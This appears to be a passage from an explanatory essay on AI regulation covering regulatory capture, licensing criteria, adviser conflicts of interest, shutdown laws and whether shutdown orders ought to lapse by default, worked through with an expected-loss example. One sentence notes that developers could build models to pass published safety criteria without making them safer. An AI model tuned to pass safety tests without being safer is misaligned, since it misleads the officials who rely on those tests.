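Established firms gain when only they can tell what a regulator wants. The simplest remedy is to publish the criteria for permission to operate and let any firm apply. Officials would have to answer by a deadline, and existing companies, unlike airlines before 1978, would have no right to contest an application. Under the Sanders bill, officials could also agree to review newcomers' models from the day the pause ended instead of working through the largest companies first. Developers could build models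 to pass the published criteria without making them safer, though officials could limit this by keeping the test questions secret. New firms would also compete for a limited number of evaluators when evaluators were most needed, and each approval would give officials one more model to watch in a crisis.

Firms can also influence a control through the experts who advise on it, so advisers should have to disclose payments, shares and past jobs. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts who advised on California's report, used to be a policy adviser at OpenAI. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators for AI, which is close to what the report recommends. None of this was secret, and it shows how small the field is, not that the advice was wrong or that she stood to gain from it. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would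 exclude many of the people who understand the subject. Disclosure alone helps others allow for an adviser's bias but doesn't improve the advice.

A company may also favour a shutdown law because it can already comply. A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quoted a supporter of the House bill who predicted that developers able to monitor and shut down their agents would win customers their competitors could not. If the law required that ability, rivals would have to build it too. The prediction may well be right, but legislators should ask which developers already have such a system before setting a deadline for the rest.

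A security agency may want to keep a power it has stopped using, as the phone-records programme showed. If a power expires unless renewed, the agency has to explain periodically why it still needs the power, but the control could also end while the danger remains.

A made-up example shows how large that risk could be. Suppose an order to shut down a model comes up for renewal, with a 20 per cent chance that the danger remains. Ending the order too early would do $100 billion of harm, and keeping it needlessly until the next review would cost $1 billion. Assume that legislators make mistakes only by failing to act. They fail to renew a necessary order 2 per cent of the time and fail to lift an unnecessary order 50 per cent of the time.

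- If the order lapses by default, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.02 × $100 billion, or $400 million.
- If it continues by default, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × $1 billion, also $400 million.

With these numbers, lapse and continuation cost the same, and lapse is the better default whenever the chance that the danger remains is below 20 per cent. This result depends on legislators rarely failing to renew an important power. If they failed 10 per cent of the time, for example because of a dispute about an appointment, lapse would cost $2 billion, five times as much as before. Continuation would then be the better default, as it would if the possible harm were larger.

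A shutdown order could instead lapse into a milder restriction. After 30 days, for example, it could let only vetted organisations use the model, much as the limits on Mythos 5 did after the June order ended. If officials then failed to act, their inaction would do less damage whether the model was dangerous or safe. But a milder restriction attracts less attention than a shutdown and harms fewer customers, so officials could more easily leave it in place for years.
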